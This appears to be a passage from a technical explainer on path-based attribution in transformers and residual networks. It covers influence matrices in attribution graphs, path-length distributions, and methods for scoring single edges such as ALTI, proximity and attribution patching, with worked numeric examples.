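Liu and colleagues compute B by applying this equation repeatedly. They start with A, then multiply by A and add A to get A² + A. Repeating this gives A³ + A² + A, and so on. The result is exact once the number of rounds reaches the length of the longest path. Similar equations can describe graphs with cycles. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a small system of equations covers all of the infinitely many paths in a graph with two nodes.

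### Absolute values, shares and a random walk

Before applying the formula, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, which discards whether an edge helps or suppresses its target. They then divide each row by its sum, so that the weights into any node sum to one and each weight is the share of the node's total input that comes from one source. Token embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so their rows remain zero.

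Dividing by the row sum also corrects a scaling problem, which arises because a raw edge weight already includes the activity of its source. Suppose feature s has an activity of 2 and adds 3 to feature t per unit of activity, so their edge has weight 6. Other sources add 4, giving t an activity of 10. Feature t adds 0.5 per unit to feature u, so their edge has weight 5, and other sources bring u's activity to 20. The contribution of s to u through t is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. Multiplying the raw edge weights gives 30, which is ten times too large because it includes t's activity as an extra factor. Multiplying the shares, 6/10 and 5/20, gives 0.15, which is the fraction of u's activity that came from s by this path (3 out of 20).

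This works because every weight in the example is positive. If the other sources had reduced t by 4 instead, the absolute values would still add up to 10, but t's activity would be only 2. The product would then no longer equal a fraction of u's activity.

Because each row sums to one, we can read the shares as the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, the walk picks one incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share, and it stops at a node without incoming edges. The probability that the walk follows a particular path is the product of the shares along it, which is the path's weight. The influence of a node on the output is therefore the probability that the walk passes through that node. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (2018) similarly interprets the entries of a matrix from its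 own backpropagation step as the transition probabilities of a random walk on a graph.

### A graph with four nodes

Take a graph with one token embedding e, two features f and g, and an output o. Feature f takes all of its input from e. Feature g takes 0.4 from e and 0.6 from f. The output takes 0.1 from e, 0.3 from f and 0.6 from g. There are four paths from e to o:

| Path | Product of shares | Weight |
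|---|---|---|
| e → o | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| e → f → o | 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| e → g → o | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| e → f → g → o | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.36 |

The weights add up to 1 because every backward walk ends at e. The longest path has the largest weight, even though it passes through three edges.

For the matrix calculation, list the nodes in the order e, f, g, o. The rows of A are (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0). The last row of each power contains the influence on the output through paths of that length:

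| Source | A | A² | A³ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| f | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.66 |
| g | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

A⁴ is zero. The direct edge from g to the output is twice as strong as the one from f, yet f has slightly more influence because g gets most of its input from f. The influences of the three nodes add up to 2.26, since a path counts towards every node it passes through. Attention flow instead treats the shares as capacities and would give f a score of 0.9, because 0.3 could pass directly and 0.6 through g.

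When we need only the influence on one output, we can skip the inverse and work backwards, as in backpropagation. The output starts with a score of 1, so g gets 0.6. Then f gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66, and e gets 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1. The full matrix B also contains the influence of every node on every other node, such as f's influence of 0.6 on g.

When there are several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues weight each logit node by its probability. Their pseudocode puts these weights to the right of B, which is inconsistent with its own convention of using rows for targets. In our example, B multiplied by the column (0, 0, 0, 1) is zero everywhere, because the output influences nothing. Putting the weights on the left gives the correct product, (1, 0.66, 0.6, 0). *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies the method to an image generator, avoids the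 problem by using rows for sources and normalising the columns.

These numbers describe the graph, and removing a feature from the actual model might have a different effect. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating (switching off) each feature. A feature's influence on the logits predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge did, and both did better than the feature's activation alone. For pairs of features, influence and the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on graphs for 86 target features and found average rank correlations of 0.68 for targets in the part of the model that processes the image and 0.55 for those in the part that processes the prompt.

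Both results suggest that influence is a fairly good guide to which features matter more, but it's less useful for predicting the size of an effect. Mazur and colleagues found that the actual change could differ by a factor of ten or more between pairs with similar influence, especially when the influence was low or moderate.

### Weighting paths by length

The plain sum treats all lengths alike, so a path of ten edges counts as much as a direct edge if the product of its weights is the same. The Katz variant, which goes back to a 1953 measure of social status by Leo Katz, multiplies the weight of each path by a factor γ for every edge on it:

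γA + γ²A² + γ³A³ + ... = (I − γA)⁻¹ − I

With γ = 1 this is B again. A value below 1 favours short paths, and as γ approaches zero, only direct edges affect the ranking. For γ below 1, the random walk stops with probability 1 − γ before each step.

The choice can reverse the order of the nodes. With γ = 0.5 in the four-node graph, the influence of g is 0.3, that of f is 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24, and that of e is 0.05 + 0.135 + 0.045 = 0.23. The plain sum ranked e first and g last. Feature g ranks above f when γ falls below 5/6.

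*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Katz variant to models that answer questions about images after writing out their reasoning. The nodes are tokens, including image patches and the words the model has generated. Each edge measures how much an earlier token contributes directly to a later one, averaged over layers. The series therefore includes an image patch's indirect influence on the answer through words in the reasoning. It is finite for any γ because tokens contribute only to later ones.

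Here the length weight also limits how much the number of paths can inflate the scores. Yuan and colleagues divide all edge weights by the largest one, so the weights into a token can add up to far more than one. In an extreme case, each of 100 tokens has an edge of weight 1 to every later token. Without the length weight, the sum over paths from the first token to the last is then 2^98, or about 3 × 10^29, and the direct edge contributes 1 of that. With γ = 0.01, the sum is about 2.7 times the direct edge's contribution.

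The method scores a token by multiplying its total influence on the selected output by one plus the total influence it receives from earlier tokens. This product counts paths that start at the token and paths that pass through it. In one example, the important evidence is a patch showing an officer's cap. The patch ranks 164th of 176 by direct edges alone, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd when all paths are counted.

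Yuan and colleagues also find this effect across their six benchmarks. They restore the highest-ranked image and text tokens step by step and measure how quickly the model's original response becomes likely again. The full method scores 0.610 on this measure. Removing indirect paths lowers the score to 0.470, a larger drop than removing any other single component causes. This result supports counting indirect paths, but it doesn't support any particular value of γ.

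Averaging over layers discards their order, whereas rollout and ALTI combine edges only in the order the layers run. In a matrix of layer averages, a two-edge path may pair a step in layer 20 with a following step in layer 3, which can't happen within a single forward pass. For tokens in the prompt, the sum therefore includes paths that information could never have taken. The problem is smaller for generated words, because the model feeds each one back in at the first layer.

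## How long the contributing paths are

The average path length depends on whether we weight all paths equally or by what they contribute. Until we come to graphs of features, path length again means the number of non-identity steps. In the three-block example, the eight paths have an average length of 1.5 when weighted equally, but only (0.8 + 2 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.01)/1.98, or about 0.6, when weighted by contribution. In a large model, the two averages can be much further apart.

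### Counted and weighted lengths

With L blocks, C(L, k) paths have length k. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution, as if a fair coin toss at each block decided whether the path enters it, and the mean length is L/2. For the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small, the mean is 12, and about 98% of paths have a length from 7 to 17.

Counting heads separately makes the average path longer, because a path can go through any one of a layer's H heads but can skip the layer in only one way. The mean number of heads on a path through L layers is therefore L·H/(1 + H). For GPT-2 small, leaving out the MLPs, this is 12 × 12/13, or about 11.1 out of a maximum of 12.

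Now suppose that every step through a head multiplies a contribution by the same factor r. A path of length k contributes r^k, so all the paths of that length together contribute

C(L, k) · (Hr)^k

and the mean length, weighted by contribution, is L·Hr/(1 + Hr). With r = 0.02, this is 12 × 0.24/1.24, or 2.3 heads.

| Heads on the path | Share of paths | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10^-14 | 7.6% |
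| 1 | 6 × 10^-12 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 4 × 10^-10 | 28.8% |
| 3 | 2 × 10^-8 | 23.0% |
| 4 to 10 | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| 11 or 12 | 76.5% | 0.00001% |

The value 0.02 is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. With r = 0.1, the weighted mean is 6.5 heads. Adding heads without making each one weaker also lengthens the contributing paths, because the mean depends on the product Hr.

### What happens when contributions cancel

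This calculation treats every contribution as positive, so it assumes no cancellation. Suppose instead that each head step reverses the direction, so that r is −0.02. The contributions by length are then 1, −2.88, 3.80, −3.04, 1.64 and so on, which add up to 0.76^12, or about 0.04, instead of 13.2. Leaving out the paths with three heads would change the total by about 80 times its size. We learn very little from an average length here, because no group of short paths approximates the output.

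A third possibility is that the paths' contributions point in unrelated directions. N perpendicular vectors of equal size add up to a vector only √N times as long as each one, so many weak paths add up to less than they would if they all pointed the same way. For path lengths zero to three, the combined sizes would be 1, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.005, and the direct path would dominate.

Real transformers seem to have substantial cancellation between paths. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) splits the derivative of a model's output with respect to an intermediate layer into four groups of paths: those that bypass the blocks, those that use only attention, those that use only MLPs, and those that mix the two. At block 6 of a vision transformer, the four groups contributed similar amounts, but the mixed group partly cancelled the rest, with a normalised cross-term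 of −0.40 (zero would mean neither cancellation nor reinforcement). Negative cross-terms also appeared in language models. In ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, the two main groups reinforced each other. The assumption that paths do not cancel may therefore be safer in networks like ResNet-18, where the research on path lengths began, than in transformers.

### Gradients in an image-recognition network

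The idea that short paths contribute the most goes back to Veit and colleagues. They trained a 110-layer network with 54 residual modules on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. More than 95% of the network's paths go through 19 to 35 modules.

"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" measured the gradient along single paths of different lengths. Each measurement began by running a batch of images forward through the whole network. On the backward pass, the gradient went only through the residual branch of k randomly chosen modules and only through the skip connection of all the others. The size of the gradient that reached the input was recorded, with 1,000 measurements for each path length k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew.

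They then multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of the paths. Our formula with H = 1 gives much the same range if the gradient shrinks to a quarter at each module. The mean is then 10.8 modules, with 97% of the weight between 5 and 17. Multiplying the average size by the number of paths assumes that gradients along paths of the same length point the same way, so this result too depends on the gradients not cancelling.

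As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, which gave an average path length of 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96%, which was not statistically significantly different from the full model's 6.10%. They conclude that long paths aren't necessary for training. But the 23 active modules still ran in sequence, each acting on the output of the earlier ones. The test therefore shows that the network can learn with fewer modules active at a time, but not that its short paths work alone.

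The other evidence comes from damaging trained networks. Deleting a single module from the residual network had no noticeable effect on its error unless that module reduced the image's resolution. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. As Veit and colleagues swapped the positions of more modules in the residual network, its error rose smoothly.

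They explain the resilience by pointing out that deletions mostly remove long paths. If we delete d of n modules, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x). After ten deletions from the 54-module network, that leaves:

| Path length | Paths surviving |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 11 | 8% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 0.04% |

Short paths survive much better than long ones, but most of the paths through 5 to 17 modules are also gone. If the gradient shrinks to a quarter at each module, the surviving paths carry only 1/1.25^10, or 11%, of the original weight. The network still classified about four in five images correctly, so the surviving paths probably don't fully explain its accuracy. The modules may also do overlapping work.

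*Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) tested the same idea by replacing depth with breadth, putting several residual functions side by side in each block while keeping the number of parameters at 1.7 million. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer network. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%. Breadth could therefore replace most of the 110 layers on this task, but some depth still helped.

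Abdi and Nahavandi also suggest that the range of effective path lengths grows more slowly than the network's depth because gradients shrink exponentially. But exponential shrinkage alone isn't enough to cause this. If each module scales the gradient by a fixed factor r, the weighted mean path length is Lr/(1 + r), which doubles when the depth L doubles. The range would grow more slowly than depth only if each module also passed on less gradient in deeper networks.

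### From gradients to forward contributions

A path's share of the gradient in an image network can differ from its contribution to a language model's prediction for several reasons. A gradient becomes a contribution only after we multiply it by the input. Veit and colleagues used the gradient to measure which paths carry the training signal, but a trained model may rely on other paths to make its predictions. The derivatives also come from a forward pass through all 54 modules, so even the gradient of a one-module path depends on the rest of the network. Convolutional networks also have no attention heads, which may not shrink contributions at the same rate as convolutional modules.

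Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured the forward side directly. They switched the residual blocks of trained image networks on and off in every possible combination and recorded the outputs. For each set S of blocks, they then calculated the part of the output that appears only when all the blocks in S are on:

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

Here T runs over all subsets of S, |S| is the number of blocks in S, and v(T) is the output with only the blocks in T switched on. In our three-block example, the outputs are 1 with no blocks, 1.5 with block 1, 1.2 with block 2 and 1.8 with both. The interaction of blocks 1 and 2 is 1.8 − 1.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.1, which is the contribution of the path through both. These interactions equal the path contributions in a linear network. They still add up exactly to the output when the network is nonlinear, so they are a natural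 replacement for path contributions.

Yan and colleagues tested all 256 combinations of the eight blocks in ResNet-18 on 10,000 images, and all 65,536 combinations of the 16 blocks in ResNet-34 on 1,000 images. Measured by squared size, the interactions peaked at five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. Interactions of up to three blocks made up only 14% of the total in ResNet-18. If every combination counted equally, the average would be four blocks in ResNet-18 and eight in ResNet-34. Weighting by squared size therefore favored larger combinations, the opposite of what Veit and colleagues found for gradients.

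The squared sizes ignore cancellation, and large interactions of opposite sign may add up to very little. Switching off half the blocks also gives the remaining ones inputs unlike any in training, which could inflate the high orders. But Yan and colleagues showed that the low-order version of the network is a different classifier. When they multiplied the output of every residual branch in ResNet-18 by 0.1, the average order fell from 5.0 to 1.1. Even multiplying by 0.5 changed the network's prediction on 95% of images.

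Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, reassess the ensemble view mathematically. They multiply the output of each of n blocks by a factor λ and expand the network in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² · Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + ...

where z is the input, Fᵢ is what block i computes, F′ⱼ is the derivative of block j, and the second sum runs over all pairs with i before j. At order k there are at least C(n, k) terms, so deeper networks add up more and more of them, and the output can explode unless something keeps it in check. Dherin and Munn see this as the reason why deep residual networks have needed normalisation layers. They also stress that the members of this ensemble share parameters, so they aren't independent models as in an ordinary ensemble.

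If every block simply multiplied its input by λ, the weighted mean length would be nλ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/n, this is about one block at any depth. With λ = 1/√n, it is about 9 for 100 blocks and 31 for 1,000. Dherin and Munn trained networks with both settings on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Accuracy, 100 blocks | Accuracy, 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, with normalisation | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.5% | 81.5% |
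| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 89.0% | 86.8% |

The setting that leaves more weight on long paths did better, especially in the deeper network. Dherin and Munn suggest that λ = 1/n suppresses the higher orders too strongly. The expansion is most informative when λ is small. It also assumes smooth blocks, but the trained networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Dherin and Munn leave transformers to later work.

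### Paths through attention heads

Dong and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect long attention paths to contribute little. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over tokens, which makes the vectors more alike. As they become more alike, the attention weights become more uniform, so the vectors converge faster. Dong and colleagues prove that in a network with only attention layers, the differences between tokens after a layer are at most a constant times the cube of the differences before it. If the constant is 1 and the differences start at 0.5, they shrink to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

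Skip connections prevent this collapse, since the path of length zero always preserves the original tokens. Dong and colleagues infer that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, and their bound for networks with skip connections is too loose to settle it. In the full model, the attention weights along a long path come from the complete residual stream, where the tokens remain different. Attention still mixes the tokens along such a path by averaging them, but they need not converge at the cubic rate.

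They therefore tested paths by length in small six-layer models with two or three heads per layer. The tasks were to memorise random labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, to sort eight letters into alphabetical order, and to find which of ten points lie on the set's outer boundary. After training each model normally, they randomly sampled paths of one length, summed only their outputs, and measured how accurately the sum solved the task. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorisation, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the boundary task. Longer paths were not much better than guessing, and paths of length zero contained no useful information.

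This is the most direct evidence for short paths in attention, but the models are tiny and none is a language model. The test also measures what paths can do alone, so it could miss a long path that makes a small correction which is useless without the short paths but matters when added to them.

Dong and colleagues also plot the distribution of path lengths for several well-known models, counting each path equally. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, is the most extreme, and its average path goes through 95 heads. The researchers speculate that models dominated by long paths are less efficient. But these distributions depend only on the numbers of layers and heads, so an untrained GPT-3 would have the same one.

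### Path lengths in attribution graphs

The length of a path in an attribution graph is the number of edges it contains. To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues add up the influence of all token embeddings on the output through paths of at most one edge, at most two, and so on. In our four-node graph, those sums are 0.1, 0.64 and 1, which gives a mean length of 2.26 edges.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A per-layer feature writes only to its own layer's MLP output, while a cross-layer feature can also write to the MLP outputs of all subsequent layers. The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1.

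The shorter path is easier to read and has fewer places where a missing feature could break the chain, but it may misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and from then on the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph leaves out this exchange, so it gives the wrong mechanism if the exchange also happens in the underlying model.

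The average of 2.3 edges matches the 2.3 heads of our earlier calculation only by coincidence. The two numbers aren't comparable, because one edge can combine many paths through attention heads, and because the absolute values in the calculation rule out cancellation.

Error nodes probably lower the average length further. The calculation includes only paths that start at a token embedding, and when traced backwards, a longer path has more chances to end at an error node instead. On another prompt, error nodes contributed 39% of the influence with the cross-layer transcoder and 63% with the per-layer transcoders. Much of what the transcoders don't capture could belong to longer paths.

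### How language models use their depth

Another approach is to skip a layer in a real language model and measure how much the output of every later layer changes. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. They compared a normal run of each problem with a run in which a layer was skipped. This comparison includes changes in where later heads attend, which a calculation with frozen attention leaves out.

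Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on predictions for future tokens, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half did. Late layers also added less to the residual stream relative to its size, except for the last few.

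This suggests that late layers mostly affect the prediction directly rather than through one another, so the final part of a path tends to be short. The experiment provides less evidence about the earlier part, because a late layer still reads a residual stream that all the earlier layers have written to.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use longer chains of computation on harder problems. They calculated the average position of the layers that influence later computation, using maths problems of different difficulty and questions with different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. The average didn't move towards later layers as the problems became harder. They separately predicted the internal states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger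 model had spread similar computations over more layers.

Training may account for part of this pattern. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use more layers. Model size and ordinary fine-tuning seem to make little difference. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained for long reasoning. It also calls for better-validated measures.

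The same experiments on Llama provide further evidence of cancellation. Csordás and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream it was added to. After the first few layers, outputs in the first half of the model mostly pointed against the stream, which they interpret as erasing information. Around the middle, the outputs began to strengthen what was already there. The assumption that paths don't cancel is therefore least reliable in the first half, where layers build on each other most.

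Similar states in successive layers can also make a model look shallower than it is. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared the residual stream across the layers of 16 language models and converted the similarities into an equivalent number of distinct states. For models with 7 billion or more parameters and 32 to 64 layers, this number was between 1.15 and 2.30. Successive states are bound to be similar because each contains everything added before it, so a low number doesn't mean that a model hardly uses its layers. Even if each of L layers added something completely unrelated to the others, the number would be 2L/(L + 1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers and never reaches 2.

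Fifteen of the 16 models were 20 to 44% below this reference value. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to layers adding similar updates, so a model can have a low value even when every layer does necessary work.

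## Scoring the contribution of a single edge

The ALTI experiments showed that the result of a path calculation depends heavily on how we score single edges. With attention and normalisation frozen, we know exactly which vectors enter a node and what they add up to. But a path calculation needs one number per edge, and there are several reasonable ways to turn a vector into a number, which can give different results about which edges matter.

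### Why the attention weight is not enough

Rollout scores an attention edge by its weight a(t, j) and ignores the length of W_OV · xⱼ, the vector that the weight multiplies. An edge with a small weight can therefore contribute more than an edge with a large one. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

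Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score an attention edge by the length of the vector it adds:

‖a(t, j) · W_OV · xⱼ‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length. They applied this score to BERT, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that BERT's heads attend strongly to the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. The vector lengths explain why. For the separator, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The result supports an earlier suggestion that attending to the separator is a way for a head to add almost nothing.

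BERT also seems to discount common words through the vectors rather than the attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the scores against human word alignments. They trained a model to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths. GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, had an error rate of 21.0%.

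### Shares of a local sum

We can measure the length of the vector on any edge, not only an attention edge. Kervadec and colleagues use the L1 norm, written ‖z‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. They divide it by the total for all edges into the same node:

share(z) = ‖z‖₁ / Σ ‖z′‖₁

This score ignores direction, so two large vectors that cancel each other both score highly. Ferrando and Voita instead use the proximity score from ALTI, which compares each vector z with the sum y at the node:

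proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

They also divide by the total over all incoming edges, so that the shares add up to one. Take a node with three incoming vectors and the sum y = (2, 2):

| Edge | Vector | L1 magnitude | Share | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z₂ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z₃ | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The two scores agree on z₁ but not on the others. z₃ has twice the magnitude score of z₂, but its proximity score is zero because its first entry points away from y by as much as its second entry points towards y.

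Proximity compares each entry of z with the matching entry of y. An entry of z counts in full if it has the same sign as y's entry and isn't larger in size. If it has the opposite sign, it counts negatively. If it overshoots, it counts as the size of y's entry minus the excess. The 3 in z₁ overshoots the 2 in y by 1, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1, so z₁ only ties with z₂. Proximity differs from magnitude only where contributions partly cancel, because when all the incoming vectors have the same signs, nothing overshoots and the two scores are equal.

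Each score also corresponds to an experiment on the node. An edge's L1 magnitude is exactly how far the sum moves, in L1 distance, when we remove only that edge. Its proximity is how much closer we get to y by keeping only that edge than by keeping no edges. Removing z₃ changes the sum more than removing z₂ does, but keeping only z₃ gets us no closer to y than keeping no edges.

Suppose we can keep two edges. Magnitude selects z₁ and z₃, which add up to (2, 1), at an L1 distance of 1 from y. Proximity selects z₁ and z₂, which add up to (3, 1), at a distance of 2. Magnitude does better here because z₃ corrects the overshoot of z₁. But if the incoming vectors are (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), magnitude keeps the two large vectors, which cancel, while proximity keeps the other two and recovers the full sum exactly.

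Both scores depend on how finely we divide the edges. Merging z₁ and z₃ into a single edge (2, 1) gives it a proximity share of 0.75, although the separate shares add to 0.5. This matters in attention blocks, where several heads can connect the same two tokens. Ferrando and Voita score each head's vector separately and then add the scores, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors and then take the length of the sum.

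### Effects on the output

A share of a local sum doesn't tell us whether an edge raises or lowers the score of the predicted token. For edges into the last position, we can find out by projecting each vector onto that token's logit. If u is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, then, leaving aside the final normalisation, the vector z adds

z · u

to the logit. These contributions keep their signs and add up to the logit however we group the edges. Suppose our node is the last one in the model, and two candidate tokens have the columns (1, 2) and (1, 0):

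| Edge | First token | Second token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| z₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z₃ | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The edge z₃, which had a proximity of zero, raises one logit and lowers the other. It contributes as much as z₂ to the model's preference for the first token. The largest edge, z₁, contributes nothing to that preference because it raises both logits equally.

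*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses this projection in a method called ALTI-Logit. The vector on an edge may come from an earlier position whose stream already mixes several tokens, so the method multiplies each projection by every input token's ALTI share of that stream. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second, so it receives 5 + 1 = 6. The sign of a contribution comes only from the projection, because ALTI shares are never negative.

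For the text "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report", the word that determines the verb's form, while the gradient and deletion methods gave more weight to other words. ALTI-Logit also agreed better with the rules of grammar across several larger test sets. A version without the ALTI shares did about as well, except when the decisive word was far from the verb. These tests assume that the model relies on the grammatically decisive word, which may not always be true.

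For edges deeper in the model, the gradient replaces u, and the score is the vector times the gradient, as in attribution graphs. At the last node, this score equals the projection.

### Differences from a contrast prompt

Many researchers compare two similar prompts to find what a model uses for a task. A common example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". A contrast prompt might swap the names. Patching replaces one internal activation with its value from the contrast prompt and measures the change in an output metric L, such as the difference between the two names' logits. Patching requires a separate forward pass for every edge.

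Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect for all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their score, edge attribution patching, is the change in the edge's activation times the gradient:

score(e) = (e_contrast − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

A negative score means that patching the edge would lower L, so the edge supports the original answer. Syed and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the score, which treats supporting and opposing edges alike.

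In our example, let L be the difference between the two logits, whose gradient is (0, 2). If the contrast prompt changes only z₃, from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), then z₃ scores (0, −2) · (0, 2) = −4 and the other edges score zero. Even z₂ scores zero, because it contributes 2 to the preference on both prompts.

The contrast prompt defines what the score measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if this prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

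The gradient also gives only a linear estimate. If L = √e and the edge's value goes from 1 to 4, the score is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, but L rises by only 1. In a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. The method fails completely if L measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original one. This distance is zero before patching and can't go lower, so its gradient is zero for every edge.

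One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, but this requires more passes through the model. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses only one backward pass. It keeps the formula above but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a prediction's score backwards through a network according to fixed rules. In practice, this coefficient is the gradient of the model when the scale of each normalisation and the factor applied by each activation function are held constant.

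Models with gated MLPs need one more rule, because a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same input. If one is 2x and the other is 3x, the product is 6x². At x = 1 the output is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12. Halving the gradient at each such multiplication corrects this, and Arora and colleagues show that it works in general. Their version of RelP also freezes the attention weights, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not do in their experiments. Arora and colleagues also use a variant that has no contrast prompt and multiplies the coefficient by the whole activation instead of the change in activation.

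The scores measure different things, and not all of them keep the sign:

| Score | What it measures | Keeps the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | where a head reads | no |
| Length of the weighted value vector | size of the added vector | no |
| L1 share | share of the local sum | no |
| Proximity | share of the local sum | no, opposing vectors get zero |
| Projection onto a logit | effect on the output | yes |
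| Activation times gradient | effect on the output | yes |
| Edge attribution patching | difference from a contrast prompt | yes, before taking absolute values |
| RelP with a contrast prompt | difference from a contrast prompt | yes |

L1 and proximity shares can be used directly as the probabilities of a random walk over the graph, but signed scores need their signs removed first.

### Magnitude against alignment

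Kervadec and colleagues compared several scores on ordinary Wikipedia text. They used each score to select subgraphs of different sizes, set all other edges to zero, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Their appendix defines the alternatives to the L1 share. For our three vectors, the formulas give:

| Edge | L1 share | L2 share | L1 relative to y | Proximity share | Cosine score |
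|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| z₂ | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| z₃ | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The L2 share uses Euclidean lengths. The cosine score depends only on the angle between a vector and y, and is 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. A tiny vector in the same direction as y therefore scores higher than a large one at a slight angle to it.

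At the same subgraph size, the L1 share produced errors no higher than the alternatives did, and scores based on magnitude generally outperformed those based on alignment. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that an update's size is a better guide than its direction to whether the model needs it.

One reason for caution is that the test suits magnitude scores. It sets edges to zero, and an edge's magnitude is exactly how much its node changes when we do that.

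The proximity score in this comparison also differs from the original, which sets negative values to zero. This version shifts all the values at a node up until the lowest is zero. Suppose a node has one edge with a value of 10, one with −5, and 100 with values near zero. The original score gives the first edge the entire share, but after the shift it gets 15 out of 515, or 3%. The selection compares edges from different nodes, so the shift can change which edges it keeps. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the score that Ferrando and Voita use.

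### Tests with contrast prompts

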